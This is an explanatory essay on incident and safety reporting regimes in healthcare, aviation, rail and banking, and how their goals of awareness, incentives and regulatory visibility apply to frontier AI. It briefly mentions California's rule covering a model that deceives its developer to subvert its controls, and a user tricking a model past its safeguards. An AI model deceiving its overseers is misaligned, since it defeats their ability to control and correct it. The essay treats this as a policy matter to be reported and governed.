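# What incident and safety reporting is for: awareness, incentives and regulatory visibility, from healthcare, finance and aviation to frontier AI

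## What reporting regimes are and the three goals set for them

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules and institutions that determine who reports accidents, near misses and known risks, to whom, how soon, and what happens afterwards. Hospitals report drug errors and surgery on the wrong body part, airlines report collisions, and nuclear plants, drug makers and railways have their own regimes. More recently, China, the European Union, California and New York have extended reporting duties to artificial intelligence. Some of those duties apply to frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models. Advocates of reporting usually give it three goals: to make people aware of risks, to give firms a reason to manage risk better, and to let regulators see what they must act on.

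### Who reports what, to whom and when

Every regime has a reporter, who files the report, and a recipient, who may be a colleague, an industry body, a government agency or the public. The trigger is the event or condition that makes a report due, and the deadline is how long the reporter then has to file it. *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005) gives Slovenia as an example. The trigger there was a "sentinel event", a serious event such as an unexpected death. The hospital had 48 hours to send the health ministry a brief description and 45 days to send a satisfactory analysis and corrective actions. The early notice lets an authority decide whether it must step in, while the later deadline gives the hospital time to find out what went wrong.

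Deadlines for reporting AI incidents are of similar length. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

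Reporting regimes can be mandatory, with legal penalties for failing to report, or voluntary, with inducements such as technical help or access to what others have reported. Many countries run both. At the time of the WHO guidelines, the Dutch health inspectorate required hospitals to report events that led to death or permanent impairment and let them decide whether to report other events.

Regimes also differ in how far they protect the reporter's identity. In an open system, everyone who receives the information learns who supplied it. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the name but does not reveal it; with an anonymous report, the recipient never knows it. Recipients can also de-identify a report by removing identifying details before passing it on, as happens in the voluntary aviation scheme that NASA runs in the United States. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms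 from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts anonymous and de-identified reports in one category, but the difference matters in practice because an analyst can phone the person who filed a confidential report and ask for details before removing the name, which is impossible with an anonymous report.

Wei and Heim use "reporting" only for a formal, one-way message from a single reporter to a single recipient, normally one with some responsibility for oversight. Sharing is an exchange among many peers, and disclosure is a release by one organisation to many readers. Writers on AI often use the three terms interchangeably.

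*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that AI developers might share with governments, outside experts and one another. Besides incidents and near misses, the list includes risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These additional items are standing disclosures, which are due on a set date, at a product release or when a model reaches a capability threshold, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they cover only what the developer thought to examine, whereas an incident report may concern a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

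### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim order what people report by how close it has come to harm. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as a model's ability to write malicious software. A hazardous situation arises when the hazard is present in an environment where it could do damage, as when a company releases that model to the public. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a model produces a political deepfake, but social media platforms take it down before it spreads. In a harm event, the damage occurs, as when attackers deploy a cyberweapon that a model wrote.

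Wei and Heim distinguish issues, which are lasting conditions (hazards and situations), from incidents, which are events (near misses and harm events). The distinction affects who can report. An incident leaves traces that a user, victim or bystander may notice. An issue that has not yet hurt anyone is found only if somebody looks for it through testing or an audit, which for AI often takes specialist skill.

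Near misses are attractive for learning because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. People also have less to fear from reporting an incident when no patient was injured. The case for studying near misses assumes that the weaknesses behind them are the ones that eventually kill people. Leape and Abookire say that nobody has proved this.

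Official definitions divide the sequence at different points. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which includes what others call a near miss. The EU's "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has occurred. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A count of "AI incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

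### Seven design choices

To work out what a reporting system for AI might look like, Wei and Heim studied nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concluded that seven dimensions describe any such system.

| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the system is for | Safety learning; accountability for harm |
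| Actors | Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | What kind of harm is at stake | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How close the matter has come to harm | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether the law compels a report | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous |
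| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

In a safety incident, the system harms, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. A rights incident involves a violation of legal, civil or human rights. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. A single event can be more than one of these, as when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and someone's property is damaged as a result.

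Wei and Heim coded 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting and found that only three addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory, and fourteen left out what would happen after a report came in. Their search ended in January 2024, and later proposals may well be more complete. Their own evidence also has a gap, because financial services was one of 22 candidate industries but was not among the final nine.

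### Three goals for frontier AI

Kolt and colleagues observe that reporting has a long history in healthcare, finance and aviation, where it serves several purposes. They name risk awareness, better risk management by developers, and regulatory visibility as its three goals for frontier AI.

Awareness matters especially for frontier AI, they argue, because models acquire capabilities that are hard to predict, so the risks keep changing. Reports of failures show where safeguards break down. Developers and officials need this knowledge in detail, with help from independent experts, and others need at least a general sense of the danger.

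The incentive goal is for firms to take more care because they have to report, or expect to, and so face scrutiny. If a developer must hand over the results of its safety evaluations, outsiders can check its claims, and it becomes harder to speed up development at the expense of safety without anyone noticing. A careless firm then has reason to spend more on safety and adopt the practices of better ones. Kolt and colleagues also count it as an incentive effect when a developer reads about another's failure and revises its own emergency plans or customer screening. Strictly, that is an effect of awareness, because the developer is acting on what it has learned and would do so even if nobody were watching.

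Regulatory visibility matters because officials cannot choose sensible objectives for a technology without knowing how it is designed and used. Timely and reliable information would let them write better standards, obtain the resources they need, and deal with risks that governments are best placed to handle. For example, national security experts might call for further tests if they learned that a model had new biological capabilities. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators may already inspect new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products.

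Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, argue about what reporting could do, but they do not measure its effects in the three industries they mention. They also concede that a duty to disclose test results might lead some firms to test less rigorously.

### The older division into learning and accountability

Healthcare had an earlier and simpler account of what reporting is for. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a landmark American report on medical error, said that reporting systems can hold providers accountable for their performance or supply information that improves safety. The Institute thought these two functions were compatible in principle but difficult to combine in practice. The report's chapter *Error Reporting Systems* calls systems whose main purpose is accountability "mandatory reporting systems".

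Leape and Abookire placed learning and accountability at opposite ends of a spectrum. Learning systems are usually voluntary, accept a wide range of events, and work best when reports are confidential. Experts look for underlying causes and recommend changes. Accountability systems are usually mandatory, cover only a list of serious events, and are backed by citations, penalties or sanctions. A system can serve both functions, though the fear of sanctions tends to discourage candour.

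Learning and awareness are the goals that match most closely between the two schemes. But learning requires someone to find a cause and change a product or procedure, while a person can be aware of a risk and do nothing about it. Leape and Abookire insist that only the response to a report improves anything. Awareness is also broader than learning because it includes the public and risks that have not yet led to an event.

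Accountability does not exactly match any of the three goals. Wei and Heim define it as imposing corrective action or penalties for past harm, or deterring unsafe behaviour in future. Deterrence is an incentive effect, but answering for past harm is a separate aim, since a family may want a hospital to account for a death even if no hospital becomes more careful as a result. Incentives can also work when nobody has done anything wrong. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) placed the uses of clinical performance data on a range from accountability to learning, with rewards for the best performers in between. A firm may take more care simply because customers will compare it with its rivals.

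Of the three goals, regulatory visibility fits Wei and Heim's account worst. They note that almost every reporting system seeks visibility by definition, and they do not list it as a separate goal. That is reasonable enough for hospitals, since a health inspectorate already understands what hospitals do and wants reports largely to find the bad ones. But an authority facing a new technology may need information to decide what rules should exist. Reports can serve this purpose without anyone being punished or the reporting firm learning anything.

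### One drug mix-up, three recipients

Suppose a nurse on a busy ward means to flush a patient's drip with salt solution but picks up concentrated potassium chloride instead, and the patient dies. The two vials look alike and stand on the same shelf.

Colleagues on the ward and in other hospitals need to know what the labels looked like, who stocked the shelf, how good the light was and what else the nurse was doing, but they don't need her name. With that account they can separate the vials the next morning. The danger in this example is real, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which sends American hospitals an alert every two weeks, was among the first to draw attention to it. It recommended removing concentrated potassium chloride from patient care units. A single hospital cannot easily change the product itself. Leape and Abookire describe a similar case, in which someone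 connected oxygen tubing to an intravenous line. The hospital on its own might label its tubes, a remedy they call weak and cumbersome. Pooled with similar reports from elsewhere, the same event could support a rule that manufacturers make connectors that do not fit each other.

The public needs less detail, because patients cannot rearrange a drug cupboard, but more context. People need to know that the danger exists, how often it has led to harm, which hospital was involved and what it has done since. Patients can then ask questions before treatment, choose another hospital where there is one, and press politicians for reform. Some will recognise what happened to them and file their own reports, perhaps about an injury that appeared only after they went home.

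A regulator needs facts it can check and act on: the hospital, the product and its maker, the date, the severity, whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, and what the hospital proposes to do. It can then warn every hospital in the country, order an investigation, demand different packaging or impose a penalty, but only if it has the staff. Leape and Abookire found that few regulatory agencies could investigate more than a small fraction of the events reported to them.

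Awareness and visibility thus depend on what a recipient does with the report. The incentive effect, by contrast, happens at the hospital and may come before there is anything to report. A manager who knows that a death from potassium chloride will reach the ministry and the newspapers has a reason to remove the drug from the shelf now.

If a second nurse notices the label in time, the error is a near miss, and a mandatory regime that covers only deaths and serious injuries does not require a report. A voluntary regime would accept one, and might also have accepted a pharmacist's note, months earlier, that the two vials looked alike.

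## Awareness: how a report becomes a lesson others can use

The nurse who spots the potassium label in time has learned about a danger, but nobody in the next hospital has. Raising risk awareness means getting that knowledge to the people who may face the danger or could remove it, in the detail each of them needs.

Collecting reports is not enough to teach these people anything. The AI Incident Database, for example, invites the public to submit cases of harm caused by AI systems and publishes a curated list. Wei and Heim regard it and similar independent databases as a good first step, but note that they often lack the information needed for safety learning and have little support from industry. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that know how the systems work. A reader can learn from an entry that a system failed,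 but not why it failed or what to do about it.

### From event to changed practice

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes a typical small error. He was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear of the controlled airspace ahead. He thought he was cleared to enter it and flew through a corner. The error had no consequences, and he sent in a report.

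Several things must happen before an error like this becomes a lesson for others. The pilot has to notice the error and report it, which takes time and means admitting a mistake. An analyst has to classify the report with others about blocked radio calls. Somebody has to investigate why the mistake was possible, including how alike the two phrases sound, how crowded the frequency was, and whether the pilot repeated the instruction back. The findings have to reach people who can use them, and those people have to change what they do, perhaps by choosing a phrase that nobody can mistake for its opposite. Finally, somebody has to check whether pilots now hear the instruction correctly, because otherwise nobody will know if the change worked.

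### The crash of TWA Flight 514

The American scheme that Accascina wrote to, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), exists because a lesson once reached only some of the people who needed it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 were approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, relying on their instruments. They misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop and everyone on board died.

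Investigators then learned that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The crew had noticed the error and reported it, and United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard the warning. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to the pilots of other airlines.

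The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the agency recognised people would not trust a scheme run by their enforcer, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA had researchers who studied human error in the cockpit, and it could not fine anyone or take away a licence. It began receiving reports on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for the work.

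### What NASA does with a report

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report to ASRS online or by post. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, look for anything urgent, group reports about the same event, and decide which ones deserve fuller study. NASA keeps a broad classification of every report but fully processes only some. InvestigateWest put that share at 20% when Linda Connell directed the system.

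For these selected reports, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. The analyst then codes the event by a standard scheme and removes everything that could identify the reporter. The top strip of the form, with the name and date of receipt, goes back to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA destroys the paper and electronic originals, so it no longer has a name to disclose, and puts the de-identified version in a public database.

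ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics, so the database contains far more about problems in the cockpit than in the hangar. Reporting is voluntary, so the totals do not measure how safe flying is.

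### The terms of the protection

The FAA makes two promises to people who file. Under a federal regulation, it does not use a report to NASA as evidence against the reporter, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It may still discover the violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. For that case it offers a waiver of the penalty, which NASA reproduces from the FAA's advisory circular. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it imposes no fine and does not suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that all of these conditions hold:

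- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

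The returned strip proves that the last condition was met. The ten-day limit also gives a pilot who suspects a mistake a reason to report it at once, before knowing whether anyone else noticed.

Even with the waiver, the finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record and counts against the pilot if there is another within five years. NASA (2023) therefore tells pilots that they can use the waiver only once in five years, though they may file as many reports as they wish. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the error from another source can still discipline its pilot.

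### Alerts and a corrected chart

NASA has no authority to correct hazards, so it writes to those who do. It sends alert bulletins about time-critical dangers and "For Your Information" notices about less urgent ones, and it discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. Between 2014 and 2023 it received some 928,000 reports and sent about 1,550 alerts, or roughly one for every 600 reports. The most common subject was the condition of airports, followed by faults in aircraft systems.

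One alert from 2023 concerned the holding pattern at Gipper, a radio beacon in the Chicago control centre's area. A holding pattern is an oval that aircraft fly while they wait, and pilots and controllers must agree on its direction. After ASRS received a report, NASA sent a notice to the FAA, where a charting office found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions. A pilot could have followed the published chart exactly and still turned in a direction the controller did not expect. The office warned the Chicago centre and said it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October.

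In the same year, NASA wrote to Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. When NASA wrote to Charlotte airport about its ramp procedures, the airport replied that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and that it was working with its controllers on accuracy. NASA lists all three cases as successes. Its evidence is the replies, which are mostly promises, so even here the final check on whether the problem was fixed is missing. A wrong chart is about the best case for a reporting system, because the fault is easy to verify, one office is responsible for it, and correcting it costs little.

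Alerts reach people who can change a chart or a runway. Since 1979, NASA has also published *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of excerpts from reports, for pilots who need to change their own habits. It typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another. These claims are plausible, but they come from an anniversary issue of ASRS's own newsletter, where NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same fifty years, and there is no version of American aviation without ASRS to compare against.

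### The railway copy

The nearest thing to a second trial of the ASRS model is on American railways. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator, began a pilot of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), modelled on ASRS. NASA again receives the reports and removes the names. The full programme started in 2014. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined by August 2022. They employed about 23% of eligible workers, and none of the seven largest freight railways was among them.

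Any pilot can write to ASRS without the airline's consent. C3RS copies ASRS, but a railway worker can use it only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator, usually together with the unions. Workers mainly fear discipline by their employer, so the employer has to give up some of its power to punish them. After NASA has processed a report, it goes to a peer review team of managers, union representatives and a federal inspector at the same railway. The team looks for the cause and recommends a remedy, which management can accept or refuse.

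GAO asked 14 railways why they had stayed out or left. It chose them deliberately rather than at random, so the counts don't show how common each objection is across the industry.

| Objection | Railways raising it (of 14) | Answer from federal officials |
|---|---|---|
| The railway has its own reporting system | 10, including all seven of the largest | Internal systems do not share lessons between companies |
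| The scheme limits discipline | 6 | Better education about the scheme's purpose would help |
| Reports arrive too late | 5 | The delay protects the reporter's identity |
| The reports may not stay confidential | 5 | Nobody knows of any breach |

The most common objection is also the weakest when it comes to awareness. United had an effective internal warning in 1974, but the industry had no way to get it to TWA.

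The argument over discipline is harder to settle. Managers feared that workers who repeatedly broke rules would file reports to escape punishment. In the CBS News report *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*, union representative Vince Verna said the companies called C3RS a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme, while he saw it as a "don't-shoot-the-messenger" one. The two descriptions can both be true, because a protection broad enough to encourage people to report honest mistakes will also cover some who ought to have known better. The railways and unions disagreed about how many.

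The complaint about delay has some merit. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass on a report. NASA held every report for at least 30 days so that managers could not easily match it to a recent event, and the review team might not meet for some time after that. NASA has since added a faster process that can warn a railway of an urgent danger within about five days.

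Many reports also had too little detail to explain what happened. One team told GAO about a report that read, in full, "I was speeding." NASA phones people who file reports to ask for more detail, but only 50–60% respond. Some don't trust the promise of confidentiality, and some don't answer calls from unknown numbers. Confidentiality is hard to keep at a small railway anyway, because colleagues can guess who was driving.

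Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrective actions the railways had taken. About 44% were administrative or organisational, such as a changed procedure, 27% were symbolic, such as a sign, and only about 16% were engineering changes. The most common action was a written communication. Reminders are cheap and a review team can often issue them itself, but changes that need money require management's consent. Only one of the sources the evaluators drew on had formally tracked whether its actions worked.

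Lessons spread poorly even from the participants to the rest of the industry. In 2022, most of the scheme's newsletters were not on a public website, and nobody published the remedies that railways described to one another at their annual meeting. In a later trial, lessons also spread poorly within one of the largest freight railways. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), a team at one terminal found that outdated terms were causing a safety problem and updated them. The team thought that other terminals probably had the same problem, but did not propose the change for them.

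Whether C3RS reduces accidents is uncertain. CBS News cites the regulator's analysis, in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways after they joined, compared with 3% at other railways over the same period. Multer and colleagues also examined the regulator's accident data and found lower rates among participants in some cases, but not consistently over time, and they could not exclude other explanations. The participants are mostly passenger lines and small freight companies that volunteered, and companies willing to volunteer may well have been improving their safety in other ways.

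Pressure after a disaster has not brought the large freight railways into C3RS. In February 2023 a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals. The following month all the largest freight railways promised to join. A working group of railway, union and federal representatives spent about two years on the terms, but the talks reached an impasse and the regulator disbanded the group in March 2025. On 24 August 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* had 21 entries, and the only one for a large freight railway was a pilot at Norfolk Southern.

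The regulator has made joining easier. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a railway may not revoke a driver's or conductor's certificate over a close call that both NASA and the review team have accepted. The protection does not cover injuries, wilful violations, serious damage or forbidden use of a phone. Previously, each railway had to apply for a waiver to offer this protection. The regulator had never refused one, so the new rule saves paperwork but addresses none of the four objections.

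### Do airlines learn from near misses?

Two statistical studies have tested whether airlines become safer after errors they know about. Neither compares airlines with and without a reporting system, so the studies cannot show what ASRS achieves.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied the accidents and incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that an airline learned more when its past errors had varied causes than when the causes were similar. They measured learning as a fall in the airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, after allowing for other influences on safety. Their explanation is that people tend to blame similar errors on a simple cause, typically the pilot, while varied errors force them to look deeper. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines with simpler operations. Generalist airlines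 learned instead from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology.

If that is right, the value of a report depends partly on who reads it. A small specialist airline has few errors of its own and gains from studying them in all their complexity, while a large and varied airline may have more use for a short, clear account of what happened elsewhere. An analyst who files every event under "human error" would probably also lose much of what people could learn from the reports.

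Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied near misses directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, using data from 1990 to 2007. They used a regression model designed for counts of rare events and compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger.

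The likely reason is that an event that ends well looks like a success. A crew that lands safely after a small fault may conclude that the safeguards worked, when the weather just happened to be good. This weakens the argument that near misses are valuable because there are so many of them, since airlines learned nothing from the quiet ones, which are the most common. Collecting more of them will not help unless somebody works out how each event would have ended with slightly worse luck and tells the people concerned.

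Both studies call for some caution because an airline that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not it has learned anything. Statistical controls only partly remove this effect, and the data include only events that somebody recorded. But chance recovery alone can't easily explain the contrast that Madsen and colleagues found between obvious and hidden dangers, since such recovery should follow both kinds of event.

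### How banks pool their losses

Banks have a different reason to learn about one another's failures. Operational risk is the risk of loss from faulty processes, people or systems, or from outside events, such as when a clerk enters the wrong amount, a trader hides his positions or a computer centre floods. Any bank can study its own small losses, which happen constantly, but ruinous ones are so rare that its records may contain none. International capital rules gave banks a further incentive, because for years a bank could use its own model of operational risk to calculate its required capital only if the model took account of losses elsewhere.

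In 2002 a group of banks founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX). Members submit their operational losses above €20,000, using common definitions for the amount, dates, line of business and type of event. ORX removes the banks' names and returns the pooled data only to members that contribute, so a bank can't read about its rivals' losses without revealing its own. Banks therefore report to gain access to other members' reports, rather than for the protection from a penalty that ASRS offers.

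The common definitions matter as much as the exchange. If one bank counts a loss before insurance and another after, or one classifies rogue trading as fraud and another as a trading loss, the pooled data misleads its users. The members had to agree on the classification before they could learn much from the data.

They mainly learn how often things go wrong and how much they cost. A record of a €3 million loss from a payment error lets a bank test whether its own estimate for such errors is too low, but it does not explain which control failed or how to fix it, the way a pilot's narrative can. Near misses that cost nothing fall below the threshold. De-identification may also fail to hide the source, as small railways complained, because anyone in banking would recognise a loss like the €4.9 billion that Société Générale announced in 2008, even without the name. The shared loss records are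 closed to small banks outside ORX and to customers who want to know how often banks make such mistakes, whereas a weekend pilot can search NASA's database for free.

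## Why the number of reports does not measure safety

A bank loss of more than €20,000 leaves a trace in the accounts whether or not anyone wants to report it. When a hospital patient catches an infection or bleeds too much, somebody on the staff has to recognise the event as harm and take the time to file a report. The number of reports therefore depends both on how much harm there is and on how much of it staff report:

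reports filed = harm events × share reported

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. The first has 100 harm events and its staff report half of them, so it files 50 reports. The second has 200 harm events, but its staff report only 14% of them, so it files 28. Ranking the hospitals by their reports would make the second look much safer, although its patients are harmed twice as often. The number of harm events is the number of reports divided by the share reported (28 ÷ 0.14 = 200). A hospital cannot work out that share from its reports alone, because it would also need to know how many events went unreported.

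### What reviewers found in patients' records

To estimate the share of harm that gets reported, somebody has to look for harm by other means and then check whether a report exists. The office that audits the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), using a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

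Nurses screened the records for signs of harm, and a coder looked for diagnoses that the patient did not have on admission. Readmission within 30 days also counted as a warning sign. Physicians reviewed the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harm events. Of these, 128 were serious, for instance because they prolonged the stay or caused permanent harm or death, and 174 were temporary harms that needed treatment.

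The investigators asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40 (14%). Staff were no more likely to report serious events than events that caused temporary harm. They had reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, and the unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

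The true share may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals answered about two years after the events, and some may have lost the paperwork or preferred not to disclose it. Some of the harm came from side effects that nobody could have prevented, rather than from errors.

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 follow-up from HHS OIG, examined harm among patients who left hospital in October 2018.

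| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had recorded | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Share that hospitals had missed | 86% | 49% |
| Share where the answer was unclear | – | 16% |

The fall from 86% to 49% probably overstates how much reporting by staff improved, because the second study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

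The two samples are also a real example of the arithmetic above. Reviewers found about 39 harm events per 100 patients in both, but the hospitals had recorded about 5 per 100 patients in the first sample and 12 in the second. Someone who saw only the hospitals' records would have concluded that care had become more than twice as dangerous in ten years.

Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals missed 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. If a teaching hospital and a non-teaching hospital each had 100 harm events, the teaching hospital would record at most 38 and the other at most 54, so the teaching hospital would look safer.

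Outside authorities learn of even fewer events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to federal or state authorities, but reported only five. States should have received eight reports and got one. Two of the events that states did not hear about had contributed to a patient's death. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but the earlier sample was similar: hospitals had to report 35 events to states and reported three.

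### Why staff leave events out

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators judged that staff probably did not think they had to report 62% of all harmful events, which made up most of the unreported ones. Often there was no visible error (12% of all events), staff expected the side effect (12%), or the harm was slight or soon put right (11%). Another 8% were common events. The remaining unreported events, 25% of the total, were of a kind that staff usually report. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of this 25%, the share of harmful events reported would have reached only 38%.

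Definitions were still the main problem in the follow-up. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospitals gave for missing events. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. It was not standard practice to record another 16%. Hospitals thought they should have caught only 8%.

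Neither list includes fear of punishment, but hospitals gave these explanations to a government auditor years later, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear is unlikely to have told her managers why. The figures are better evidence that hospitals define harm narrowly than that staff feel free to report it.

Staff report some kinds of harm more than others, so the reports also give a distorted picture of what goes wrong. In the 2012 study, staff reported every patient fall but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and the hospital trains people to report it, while an infection or a blood clot develops over days. Administrators worried that they were spending too much on preventing events that are easy to see.

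Even serious falls can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital, according to a September 2025 finding listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. It's hard to believe that staff didn't notice these falls.

### Drugs and medical devices

Drug regulators depend heavily on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected studies that compared these voluntary reports with the number of reactions researchers found through intensive searches. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. In the middle half of the studies, this share ranged from 82% to 98%. The share reported therefore ranged from 2% to 18%, so two drugs that cause equal harm could differ ninefold in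 their number of reports.

Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of the 674 cases over six years. At a single Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a regulator comparing their report counts would learn more about reporting habits than about the drugs.

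Reports on medical devices can also be late or lack valid dates. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, injury or malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, and 9.1% of all reports came more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Other reports had missing or invalid dates, so they may or may not have been late. Together, the two groups made up nearly 30% of all reports.

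Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) notes that three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports. This makes trends hard to interpret, because a manufacturer's devices look safe while its reports are overdue, then seem to have suddenly become dangerous when it files them.

### Are hospitals that report more less safe?

If reports measured harm, hospitals with high reporting rates should do worse on other measures of safety. English hospitals sent their incident reports to one national system for many years, which makes England a good place to check. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 5.9 million reports from a decade.

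Researchers found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. Hospitals that reported more had fewer legal claims per bed. Reporting rates were also higher where staff said the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what it had done about incidents.

The English data suggest that a high reporting rate reflects openness more than danger. But the correlations with staff opinion were weak, and a death rate is a crude measure of safety, because most harm does not kill and many patients die despite good care. The data are a reason not to punish hospitals for reporting a lot, but they don't justify treating a high reporting rate as proof of safety, since an open hospital can still be dangerous.

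### Better ways to measure harm

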